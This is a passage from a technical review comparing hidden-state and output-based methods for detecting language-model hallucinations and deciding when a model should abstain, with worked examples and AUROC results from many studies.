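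A further test supports their conflict explanation. They asked Llama 3 8B directly whether each FAVA text contained a hallucination, then dropped the false texts that it failed to recognise. The AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.73, as the explanation predicts, but a developer could also have detected the hallucinations in the remaining false texts by asking the model.

### Movement through the layers

An answer's vectors also change from layer to layer. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang and colleagues (2025) average the vectors of the answer's tokens at each layer and track how the average changes in length and direction. For example, a vector that goes from (3, 4) to (6, 8) doubles in length but keeps its direction. Going from (3, 4) to (−4, 3) would instead turn it by 90 degrees and leave its length the same.

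How these changes are combined makes a large difference. *D2HScore* (Ding, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two variants of Chain-of-Embedding. For Qwen1.5-7B on GSM8K, one had an AUROC of 0.71 and the other 0.43, which is worse than guessing.

Ding and colleagues object that averaging treats all tokens alike. Their own score combines two quantities. Dispersion is the average distance of the answer's token vectors from their centre c at a given layer:

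dispersion = (1/T) Σ ‖h_t − c‖

Drift measures how far the average vector of the tokens the last token attends to most moves from one layer to the next. Ding and colleagues expect that, for a sound answer, the token vectors are varied and the model refines them through the layers, so they treat low dispersion and low drift as warnings. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, dispersion had an AUROC of 0.74 and drift 0.76.

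The combined score's AUROC varied widely. For Llama 2 7B, it was 0.62 on GSM8K and 0.60 on MMLU. For a Llama model trained to reason at length, it was 0.93 on MMLU and 0.98 on Belebele, a reading test, but only 0.65 on GSM8K. The very high figures may partly reflect unfinished answers. Ding and colleagues stopped every answer at 1,024 tokens and counted it as correct only if it matched the reference. An answer cut off mid-reasoning would therefore count as a hallucination, and a detector could recognise it without detecting any false statement. Simple measures of output confidence also did unusually well on those two tests.

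Dispersion and drift depend on both vector length and answer length. If every vector doubles in length, both quantities double, so layers with longer vectors count more in the averages across layers. Short answers also tend to have low dispersion because each token shifts the centre towards its own vector. If the token vectors are independent, the expected squared distance from the centre in an answer of T tokens is 1 − 1/T times the value it approaches in long answers, which is 50% for two tokens and 95% for twenty.

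Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, measure what causes the movement. For each token, they compare two sets of shares. One shows how strongly the token attends to each token in the context, and the other shows how far the layer's update points towards the vectors of those same tokens:

ICR score = Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares

A low score means that the update follows attention, so it mostly moves information already in the text. A high score suggests that the feed-forward block has added something from the model's stored knowledge. The ICR Probe averages each layer's scores over all tokens and feeds the averages to a small neural network trained on labelled answers.

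Across three models and four datasets, the probe's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.84. The *LLM-Check* baseline scored 0.52 to 0.58 in the same tests. When Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its AUROC fell by about 9% on average but stayed at 0.66 or above.

They also applied the probe to single tokens, which they hadn't trained it to do. The results show why pooling is difficult. One model wrongly named a military draft as "The Vietnam War draft." The probe gave "Vietnam" a 19% chance of being correct, but gave "The" 98% and the full stop 99%. The average over all seven tokens was 52%, only slightly lower than the 58% for a correct answer, "The Cree." Taking the lowest value would not have helped, because in both answers it belonged to a blank space (3% and 6%).

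The methods differ in what a developer has to supply:

| Method | What it measures | Labelled answers? | Several samples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level Mahalanobis distance | Distance from tokens of correct answers | Yes | No |
| EigenScore | Agreement between answers | No | Yes |
| Hidden score | Volume spanned by token vectors | No | No |
| D-Score | Number of active directions | To choose the layer and cutoffs | No |
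| Chain-of-Embedding | Changes in length and direction | No | No |
| D2HScore | Spread of tokens and movement between layers | No | No |
| ICR Probe | Whether updates follow attention | Yes | No |

### Is a spread-out answer a good sign or a bad one?

Raimondi and colleagues treat spread across many directions as a warning, and the hidden score likewise treats a large volume as one. Ding and colleagues treat a wide spread as reassuring. They may all be right, because the three measures can disagree about the same vectors. Consider two answers of two tokens each:

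| Measure | Supported answer: (10, 0) and (−10, 1) | False answer: (4, 0) and (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| D-Score with τ = 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Hidden score | 2.30 | 2.77 |
| Dispersion | 10.0 | 2.8 |

The supported answer's vectors are long and lie almost along one line, while the false answer's are shorter and point in two separate directions. The false answer has the higher D-Score and hidden score but the lower dispersion, so all three detectors would correctly flag it.

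This shows only that the findings are compatible. The studies also used different texts. Ding and colleagues mostly scored the models' own answers to maths and multiple-choice questions, while Raimondi and colleagues had models read finished texts. A model that loses track of a maths problem may produce repetitive vectors, and one that reads a false sentence may produce conflicting ones. None of these studies computed both dispersion and the D-Score on the same answers, which would be the obvious test.

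Yeats and colleagues did compare two measures of spread on the same texts, and found that the direction depends on the defect. They built answers to questions about multiplication, the years of historical events, and how often a word appears in a list, then damaged the answers in controlled ways and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B. Alongside the hidden score, they computed the matrix entropy, which is high when the eigenvalues of G are nearly equal. These are the AUROCs for multiplication, with high values as the warning:

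| Defect | Hidden score | Matrix entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Large numerical error | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Answer repeated with different numbers | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Answer cut short | 0.99 | 0.00 |

The two measures agree on wrong numbers but give opposite results for the other two defects. An AUROC of 0.00 means perfect separation in the wrong direction. Length probably explains much of the disagreement. Repetition makes the text longer, which raises the maximum possible entropy (log m for m tokens), but repeated sentences have nearly parallel vectors, which lower the volume per token. Cutting an answer short has the reverse effect. A developer therefore can't tell from a high matrix entropy whether an answer is false or merely repetitive.

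### Correcting for the subject

In the same experiment, the hidden score had an AUROC for large errors of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.69 on history and 0.53 on counting. When Yeats and colleagues mixed the three subjects, it was 0.57. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold worked for all of them.

They corrected for this by comparing each answer with altered copies of itself. If the answer is 12, they replace it with 7, 10, 11, 13, 14 and 17, score all the copies, and compute

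corrected score = (score of the answer − average score of the copies) / standard deviation of the copies

Suppose a correct maths answer scores 5.0 and its copies average 5.4 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A correct history answer scores 7.0 and its copies average 7.4 with the same standard deviation. A threshold of 6 would wrongly flag the history answer, but both answers have the same corrected score, −2. On the mixed subjects, the correction raised the hidden score's AUROC for the smallest errors from 0.56 to 0.96.

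The correction also makes the detector test whether the model responds differently to this number than to its neighbours, rather than whether the text has an unusual shape. That is closer to testing whether the model knows the fact. The correction should help little when the model doesn't know the answer, because 1952 and 1953 would then look equally plausible.

It also needs extra runs of the model, the exact position of the answer and a sensible set of alternatives. Alternatives are easy to choose when the answer is a number. In an example from Yeats and colleagues, the altered copies of the wrong answer 11 to "What is 4 x 3?" include the right answer, 12. For a wrong birthplace, a developer would have to choose other towns without knowing whether the right one was among them.

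### Training a detector on individual names and dates

Labels for individual tokens avoid much of the pooling problem. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, had models write long, detailed answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check names, dates, citations and similar details. They used the labels to train a linear probe that reads each token's hidden state near the end of the network:

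p_t = σ(w · h_t + b)

Here w and b are learned, and σ turns the result into a probability that the token belongs to a false detail. The score for a name or date is the highest probability among its tokens. In a phrase such as "born in 2002", only the last digits may be wrong, so training gradually shifts from scoring every token in the phrase to scoring the one with the highest probability. This maximum covers only a few tokens, so a long answer doesn't raise the score of each date, but it does create more chances for a false alarm.

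For Llama 3.3 70B, the probe's AUROC was 0.87 on long factual answers and 0.87 on medical questions that it had not been trained on. A stronger version, which also trains small additions to the model's weights, reached 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. In the long factual answers, the stronger version caught about 72% of the false details at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones.

Probes trained on long answers transfer better to short ones than the reverse. Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long text, while those trained only on long text lost less than 0.05 on trivia. The labels are also imperfect: in a test with errors deliberately added to Wikipedia passages, the labelling system found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

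The probes work almost as well on text that another model wrote. When Obeso and colleagues had one model read another's answers, the AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of the result for its own. The probes therefore seem to detect whether a detail is plausible to the model reading it, more than a trace of how the text was produced. Probes on larger models performed better, and probes on every model performed better on text from smaller models. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may lack the knowledge to confirm a correct detail from a larger one.

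This method is best suited to invented details. Obeso and colleagues say its main limitation is errors in the relationship between real things. In "Barack Obama was born in Chicago", for example, the person and the city are real, and only the link between them is wrong. Cheang and colleagues' probes had the same difficulty with errors based on a strong association. The labelling system can mark a longer phrase when no single name is wrong, so the probe is trained on some relational errors.

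## Do these signals add anything to output probabilities and trained probes?

Hidden states can improve on a detector that already uses the model's output, but the improvement was small in the most careful comparison so far, which used whole hidden states and labelled examples. An activation norm reduces each hidden state to one number, which in an ordinary classifier is closely tied to the model's confidence.

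### Is a norm independent of confidence?

The hidden-classifier theorem already suggested that a small norm is a form of low confidence. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed for image classifiers, makes the connection easier to see. It combines all the logits z₁ to z_K into one number:

E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

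Familiar images tend to have low energy E, so the detector rejects an image if −E is too small. When one logit is much higher than the rest, −E is almost equal to that logit.

The energy score uses information that output probabilities leave out. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave its top class a probability of 1.0 for a familiar image and 0.99 for a photograph of a house number. The negative energy, −E, differed more, at 11.19 for the first image and 7.11 for the second. Across six OOD datasets, replacing the top probability with the energy score lowered the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on two of the datasets.

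To see how energy depends on the norm, take a final layer without biases. Each logit is then r·s_k, where r is the norm and s_k is the logit for a vector of length 1 in the same direction. This gives

−E = log Σ exp(r·s_k)

rate of change of −E with r = Σ p_k·s_k

where p_k is the probability of class k. If any s_k is positive, −E rises with the norm once the vector is long enough. With s = (2, 1), increasing r from 1 to 10 raises −E from 2.3 to 20.0 and brings the top probability close to 100%. A developer who combined the norm with the top probability in such a classifier would partly be counting the same thing twice.

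A language model's final normalisation breaks this link, so the norm could carry separate information. Even so, Zhang, Ding and colleagues found that norms in late layers were correlated with the entropy of the output.

### Scores built on raw logits

Several methods for language models use the size of the logits instead of the norm. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, discards part of that size:

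logit of the chosen token = log of its probability + (−E)

Logits of 2 and 1 give two tokens probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 20 and 19. Only −E differs.

*Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) treats the largest logits as evidence, counting negative ones as zero. The total is 3 in the first case and 39 in the second. On this reading, the model has little support for either token in the first case and good support for both in the second. The idea addresses a real problem, because probabilities can't separate these cases.

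However, nothing in ordinary training gives the total this meaning. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding 18 to every logit doesn't change it. Logits can also be high for reasons unrelated to the input. *TriScore* (2026) notes that some classes in an image classifier have systematically larger logits and subtracts each class's average logit before computing the energy.

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, tested raw logits on factual questions. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and averages the raw logits of the tokens in each group. They compared it with semantic entropy.

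| Model and questions | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy when all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese questions | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese questions | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

The last column covers questions on which every sampled answer had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero for all of them, so its AUROC is 0.5. These cases matter because in some datasets nearly half of such answers were wrong.

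Ma and colleagues used semantic entropy as their only baseline, so the source of the gain is unclear. The raw logit is the log probability plus an extra term, −E, and the log probability also varies among unanimous answers. To show that −E contributes anything, they would have needed to test the log probability alone.

### How a good score can add nothing

Suppose a model gives six answers, and a developer has three signals for each:

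| Correct? | Confidence | Norm | Contradicts an earlier answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 19 | No |
| Yes | 0.8 | 18 | No |
| No | 0.7 | 17 | Yes |
| Yes | 0.6 | 16 | No |
| No | 0.4 | 14 | No |
| No | 0.2 | 12 | No |

Confidence ranks the correct answer above the wrong one in eight of the nine pairs, for an AUROC of 0.89. The norm has the same AUROC because it puts the answers in the same order, so combining it with confidence does not change the ranking. The contradiction signal has an AUROC of only 0.67, but it flags the one wrong answer that confidence ranks too high, so the two together separate correct from wrong answers perfectly.

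*HalluCXR* (2026) gives a real example of such overlap in models that describe chest X-rays. Response length alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.843. A predictor that also used confidence and two properties of the query reached 0.858.

### What hidden states add to the output

Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured this added value directly. Their baseline combines five sources of information:

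- the identity of the answer, such as the chosen letter
- its length and format
- its text
- token probabilities and agreement among sampled answers
- the prompt

The first detector used a logistic regression for each of five sources and another to combine their scores. The second detector added a score from a hidden state about 70% of the way through the model. Both used the same training and test splits.

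There were two cybersecurity tasks. In the open-ended one, the model read a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gave its catalogue identifier. An answer counted as wrong only if it contained an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real but incorrect identifier passed. The other task used multiple-choice questions.

| Task and model | Output only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain |
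|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Identifiers, Qwen2.5-7B, adapted hidden state | 0.9889 | 0.9780 | 0.9931 | 0.0043 |
| Identifiers, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8221 | 0.8292 | 0.8498 | 0.0277 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 |

For the adapted version, Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a statement that the identifier exists and took the hidden state from that statement. This made the hidden state a much better detector by itself, but the combined score barely changed.

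Hidden states used alone did best on the identifiers, but they also added least to the output baseline there, which was already close to perfect. The baseline did so well largely because the same invented identifiers often appeared in both training and test data. With Qwen, the identifier string alone had an AUROC of 0.9826. Hidden states might add more on identifiers the detector had never seen, but Li and colleagues couldn't estimate performance on those.

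The gains also differ less between the tasks when measured as a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC. Without the adapted version, they close 14% of that distance on the identifiers and 16% to 17% on multiple choice.

A weaker baseline would have made hidden states look far more useful. When Li and colleagues removed token probabilities and sample agreement from the baseline for Qwen on multiple-choice questions, the baseline's AUROC fell from 0.820 to 0.568. The gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.029 to 0.257, even though the combined detector performed worse than before.

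These gains come from vectors with thousands of coordinates. They aren't a strict upper limit on what the norm could add, because a logistic regression can't compute the norm from the coordinates. A small neural network can approximate it, but when Li and colleagues used such a network on Qwen's hidden states, the gains were only 0.0024 and 0.0045.

### What a learned direction captures

A probe can distinguish activations that have the same norm. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but a probe that subtracts the second coordinate from the first gives −1 for (3, 4) and 1 for (4, 3). A norm also ignores the sign of every coordinate and depends mostly on the largest ones, whereas a probe can learn to ignore a massive activation and rely on many small coordinates.

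Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, used this flexibility to estimate how much a model knows about a subject from its name alone. Their probe, KEEN, works as follows:

1. The model reads "This document describes" followed by the name.
2. KEEN takes the hidden states of the name's last token from three consecutive layers, about three quarters of the way through the model.
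3. It rescales each coordinate to run from 0 to 1, which stops large coordinates from dominating, and averages the three vectors.
4. It multiplies the result by learned weights and converts the sum into a predicted accuracy between 0 and 1.

Gottesman and Geva trained and tested KEEN on 3,472 subjects, with about five questions each. Across six models, its predictions correlated at 0.58 to 0.68 with the share of questions the model answered correctly, and at 0.66 to 0.77 with the share of true claims in biographies the models wrote. Wikipedia page views correlated at most at 0.32 with the first measure and 0.36 with the second.

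This suggests that hidden states contain information beyond a subject's fame, but the comparison probably understates how well page views predict. A few subjects have far more views than the rest, and the correlation used here measures only linear relationships. The logarithm of page views, or their rank, would have been a fairer baseline. In the test by Cheang and colleagues, which depended only on rank, page views performed nearly as well as a probe.

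Better evidence comes from an experiment that changed a model's knowledge. When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain subjects, KEEN's scores for those subjects rose, even though the subjects were no more famous than before. Scores for other subjects tended to fall. However, KEEN gives each subject a single score and doesn't score individual facts.

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared a single number with a learned direction more directly. HalluShift, one of the 22 detectors it tested, measures how far the hidden state turns between two layers. DRIFT, the paper's own probe, uses the full difference between layers and learns which directions matter. With Llama 3.3 70B on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, HalluShift had an AUROC of 0.31 and DRIFT had 0.91. Some of DRIFT's lead may come from wording, because a control that used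 only the answers' text had an AUROC of 0.77.

### Do trained detectors work on new data?

Because a probe is flexible, it can also learn cues that hold in only one dataset. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) found such a cue in the RAGTruth dataset, as they report in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*. RAGTruth's responses come from three tasks, which are answering questions, writing text from structured data, and summarising.

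One leading detector, ReDeEP, tracks how much a model relies on the supplied text and on stored knowledge. For Llama 2 7B, its AUROC was 0.73 over the whole dataset but only 0.64, 0.40 and 0.58 within the three tasks. The overall figure is higher because 86% of the responses written from structured data contained hallucinations, compared with about half of the others. A rule that flagged every response from the structured-data task, whatever its content, had an AUROC of 0.71.

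Dubanowska and colleagues then took detectors developed on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages:

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on hidden states | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Random forest on hidden states | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA, a small neural network on hidden states | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

ReDeEP's settings need tuning even though it isn't a trained probe. So a score computed without labels can fail in the same way as a trained probe if someone chooses its layer or threshold on one dataset.

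Developers can expect a detector to transfer much better between datasets with the same kind of question than between different tasks. *HaluNet* (2025) used a model's internal signals to train a detector on one set of short factual questions, then tested it on another. With Llama 3 8B, the AUROC on Natural Questions was 0.779 when the detector was trained on that dataset and 0.749 when it was trained on SQuAD.

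### What could explain an AUROC of 98%?

*MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) reports far better results. Its detector combines information about the next-token probabilities with statistics from hidden states at 32 depths, including the L2 norm and how it changes between layers. A neural network and several other classifiers then classify the answer as correct or hallucinated. On HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, the AUROC was 0.984 with Mistral 7B and 0.986 with Llama 2 7B.

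The models in this test read answers they hadn't written, so a detector can succeed by recognising what kind of text it has been given. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports that HaluEval's false answers are longer on average than its correct ones. Hidden-state norms vary with a token's position, so they could reveal an answer's length even if they carried no information about its truth.

Alvi and colleagues also tested their detector on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was about 0.98, but it may have relied on who wrote each answer. The correct answers were the dataset's reference answers, while a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, wrote all the false ones. Distinguishing the two sources would be enough to get a high score.

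Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured how well wording alone can identify hallucinations. Their text-only control, which uses no hidden states, had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval. DRIFT had 0.96 on the supplied answers, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its own. MultiHaluDet may not use the same cues, but none of its thirteen baselines relies only on length or wording, so we can't take its 98% as a measure of how well it detects a model's own errors.

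### Baselines for a fair test of the norm

Each of these problems points to a baseline that a norm should have to beat or improve:

| Baseline | What the norm might be measuring instead of knowledge |
|---|---|
| Probability and entropy of the output | Confidence |
| Agreement among sampled answers | Uncertainty already visible in the answers |
| Token counts for the name, prompt and answer | Length and position |
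| Classifier that uses only the text | Wording or authorship |
| Page views or training frequency, by rank | Fame |
| Task label | Different error rates between tasks |

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) scores an answer by how entropy is distributed over its tokens, which takes only a single run. In tests on eight datasets and ten models, this output baseline performed about as well as methods that sample several answers. For a norm measured at the prompt point, the closest output baseline is the entropy of the first answer token, which comes from the same run.

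The test should also include a linear probe on the same hidden state, to show how much of the available information the norm discards. If labels are available and the probe does much better, there is little reason to use the norm.

The test could follow Li and colleagues by combining the baselines, adding the norm as another score, and measuring the gain on the same splits. The model should write its own answers. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning on one dataset and testing on another, which for a norm means fixing the layer, token and direction before testing. As a further check on length, the test could report AUROC separately for short and long outputs, as *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does for its detector.

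Such a test needs many questions to detect a small gain. With 1,746 multiple-choice questions, the 95% confidence interval for Llama's gain of 0.039 was 0.026 to 0.052. If the norm's true gain were 0.01, a test with similar precision might not distinguish it from zero.

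## Can such a signal decide when a model should abstain?

A signal can rank questions well and still be poor at deciding which ones a model should answer. Suppose a model would answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and get the other 100 wrong because they lie outside its knowledge. A detector that stops 90% of the 100 and 20% of the 900 would prevent 90 wrong answers, but also 180 correct ones.

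| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Questions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| Gate | 720 | 10 | 270 |

The gate blocks 90 wrong answers and 180 correct ones, and lets 10 wrong answers through. The error rate on answered questions falls from 10% to 1.4%, but two-thirds of the blocked answers would have been correct.

This would be a strong detector. If its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUROC is 0.93, as high as that of the best probe that Cheang and colleagues trained to separate guesses from correct answers. With a weaker signal, the gate would stop far more good answers. At an AUROC of 0.76, one of the values worked out earlier for a 5% gap in norm, it would stop about 550 good answers to catch the same 90 bad ones.

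So many good answers are lost because there are nine times as many of them as bad ones. If half of the 1,000 questions were outside the model's knowledge, the original detector would prevent 450 bad answers and lose only 100 good ones.

### What a wrong answer costs

Whether the gate is worth using depends on how much harm a wrong answer does relative to the benefit of a right one. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −c and an abstention 0, the 1,000 questions score 900 − 100c without the gate and 720 − 10c with it. The gate raises the total only if c is greater than 2, so it might suit a tool that gives drug doses but not a trivia game.

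The same reasoning gives a threshold for a single question. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering is worth p − (1 − p)c on average, so it should answer when

p > c / (1 + c)

For c = 1 the threshold is 50%, for c = 4 it is 80%, and for c = 99 it is 99%. If wrong answers carry no penalty (c = 0), the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. Abstaining can carry a penalty too, for example if the user has to wait for a human expert. If that penalty is a, the threshold falls to (c − a)/(1 + c). With c = 4 and a = 0.5, it is 70%.

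An activation norm isn't a probability, so a developer can't compare it directly with a confidence threshold of 80%. The developer first has to collect questions with known answers, record the norm and whether the model was right on each one, and fit a curve that converts the norm into a probability of being right.

### Why a threshold may not carry over

That curve applies only to the model, layer, prompt template and mix of questions it was measured on. Norms depend on the weights and on the token's position, so a cutoff of, say, 15 in one model has no meaning in another. The mix of questions matters even if the model stays the same. In the example above, a question the gate stops has a 33% chance of being outside the model's knowledge (90 of 270). If half of all questions were outside its knowledge, the chance would be 82% (450 of 550). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one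 does good, the gate should stop such questions only in the second case.

Models also differ in how readily they abstain on their own. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 1,000 multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain. Their abstention rates ranged from 27% to 82%. The study excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

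In another test, Kumaran and colleagues told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated percentage. The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. They had to try 20 rewordings to find a suitable one. Even GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold literally. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

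A rule applied outside the model avoids misread instructions, but someone has to reset it for new data. Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You Only Pass Once* on a related problem, deciding whether a passage contains enough information to answer a question. Their score measures how far a hidden state lies along a fixed direction, which is the average hidden state for sufficient passages minus the average for insufficient ones. They compared it with two trained alternatives on four datasets, using Qwen2.5-7B.

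| Method | Correct decisions on the same dataset | On a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed direction, threshold reset | 82.5% | 80.2% |
| Trained edit to the hidden states | 84.2% | 67.8% |
| Trained additions to the weights | 91.2% | 68.9% |

Simply asking the model whether the passage was sufficient gave 71.3%, so both trained methods did worse than asking once the dataset changed.

Luo and colleagues set the fixed direction's threshold at the median score of unlabelled questions from the new dataset, which works because exactly half of their test questions were unanswerable. If only 100 of 1,000 questions were unanswerable, a median threshold would make the model abstain on 500 questions, at least 400 of them answerable. A developer who doesn't know the share of unanswerable questions needs some labels from the new setting to set the threshold.

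### Gates before and after the answer

A system can apply the gate before the model starts writing or after it has written something. Applying it early saves computation and lets the system look the subject up instead of answering from memory, but waiting gives the detector more data.

In July 2026, Brzezinka compared the two after extending his study of famous and invented Polish names to cover the full range of popularity. The new collection has 1,440 names of real and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. For each category, he took 300 real names, sorted them into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and added 60 invented names with similar token counts. He tested twelve models from four families. Bielik and PLLuM have extra training in Polish, and Gemma-4 and Qwen3 are general multilingual models.

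His probe learned to separate names in the top three popularity groups from invented ones. In the Bielik and PLLuM models, its score also rose with page views among real names, with average rank correlations of 0.28 to 0.57. In Gemma-4 and Qwen3, the correlation was never above 0.11. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 8B had a correlation of 0.19 and PLLuM's version of the same model, further trained on Polish text, had 0.36. The score therefore seems to reflect how much text about these people and places a model was trained on.

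To compare the gates, Brzezinka used the largest model from each family and 320 of the entities, a quarter of them invented. He ranked the entities by each score and calculated the error rate among answered questions at every level of coverage. The average of these error rates is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and lower is better. In the five-question example from the start of this reference, the error rates were 0%, 0%, 33%, 25% and 40% as coverage rose from one question to five, for an average of 0.20. A perfect ranking would give 0.13, and a random one 0.40 on average.

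| Gate | Acts | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-14B | PLLuM-12B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Before | 0.701 | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.712 |
| Dispersion | Before | 0.719 | 0.916 | 0.852 | 0.771 |
| Entropy of the first answer token | Before | 0.722 | 0.985 | 0.886 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | After | 0.697 | 0.944 | 0.811 | 0.381 |
| MIND | After | 0.785 | 0.967 | 0.841 | 0.353 |
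| EigenTrack | After | 0.712 | 0.964 | 0.909 | 0.383 |
| D2HScore | After | 0.728 | 0.986 | 0.972 | 0.405 |
| No gate | | 0.841 | 0.978 | 0.922 | 0.600 |

MIND and EigenTrack are trained detectors that use the answer's hidden states, and Brzezinka tested his own adaptations of them. Averaged over the four models, all four late gates did better than the probe. Semantic entropy had the best average, 0.708, compared with 0.797 for the probe (lower is better).

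Nearly all of that lead comes from Gemma, the only one of the four models that refused to answer. The language model that judged the answers marked about 88% of refusals as correct. A late gate can detect a refusal and let it through, while an early gate blocks the unfamiliar names on which Gemma was about to refuse. The early gates therefore look worse than no gate, because most of the refusals they block would have been marked correct. After Brzezinka removed the refusals, Gemma got 90% of the remaining names wrong, and no gate could separate those from the names it got right.

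Without Gemma, the averages are 0.817 for semantic entropy, 0.825 for the probe, 0.829 for dispersion, and 0.86 to 0.90 for the other three late gates. One forward pass then does almost as well as five sampled answers. But Qwen3 got only 7 of the names mostly right and PLLuM only 25, so a few names could change the scores in their columns.

The most informative result is for Bielik. A perfect gate would score about 0.55 on this model, and the probe covers roughly half the distance between no gate and a perfect one. The answers the probe lets through are still mostly wrong at most levels of coverage, because the questions are hard for Bielik. The model's accuracy rose from 6% on the least-viewed names to 68% on the most-viewed.

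It is unclear how much the probe adds to fame, as measured by page views. The paper calls the probe a better gate than page views on Bielik, but it reports an area of 0.662 for the probe and 0.606 for page views, and it defines lower as better. A separate statistical test suggests that the probe's score helps predict errors in Bielik and Qwen3 after accounting for page views and category. Brzezinka did not include a plain activation norm in any of these comparisons.

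The study also shows that a familiarity score can be a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right. Brzezinka calibrated the probe to predict whether a name was real. As predictions of wrong answers, the probe's probabilities were off by 41 to 64 percentage points on average.

### The signal can be there and the model can still answer

Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM each wrote 1,600 answers in this test without refusing once, even about invented people. Yet the probe separated real from invented names in all three models with an AUROC of at least 0.859. Gemma refused 44% of the time on real names and 62% on invented ones. It refused between 52% and 64% of the time on real people but only 3% on cities, so part of its behaviour looks like general caution about biographies.

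Brzezinka directly manipulated familiarity in Gemma to test whether it affects refusal. Using earlier data on athletes, he subtracted the average layer-30 hidden state for obscure and invented names from the average for famous ones. He added a multiple of the resulting vector to the residual stream while the model wrote. Pushing famous athletes towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate from 24% to 100%. When he pushed obscure and invented athletes towards "familiar", the rate fell from 73% to zero and the model invented biographies for them. Random vectors of the same length produced broken text but no refusals.

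The smallest push that eliminated refusals was about 13% of the hidden state's length, and the push that made refusal universal was about 39%. Both pushes are large compared with the 5% difference in norm that Cheang and colleagues found, and they change the hidden state's direction as well as its length. Brzezinka also applied them at every token and computed their direction from the same athletes he tested. The experiment shows that this direction can control refusal in Gemma, but not that the ordinary signal at the prompt point normally does.

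Ferrando and colleagues found their directions for familiar and unfamiliar names with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs, counting a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They looked for directions that were active on unknown names of every type and inactive on known ones, or the reverse. The directions that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers.

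The dictionary came from the base model, before chat training. Adding the "unknown" direction still made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and removing that direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Chat training had apparently connected refusal to an existing signal. The direction also affects recall, since adding it to a famous name reduced later layers' attention to the name, which is how they normally retrieve facts about it. But Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the hidden state, so the signal may have a much weaker effect at its natural level.

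Another direction, found in the hidden states at the end of the prompt, was active on phrases such as "for reasons unknown". Among questions that a small chat model did answer, this direction separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The hidden states therefore contained some warning of errors before the model made them.

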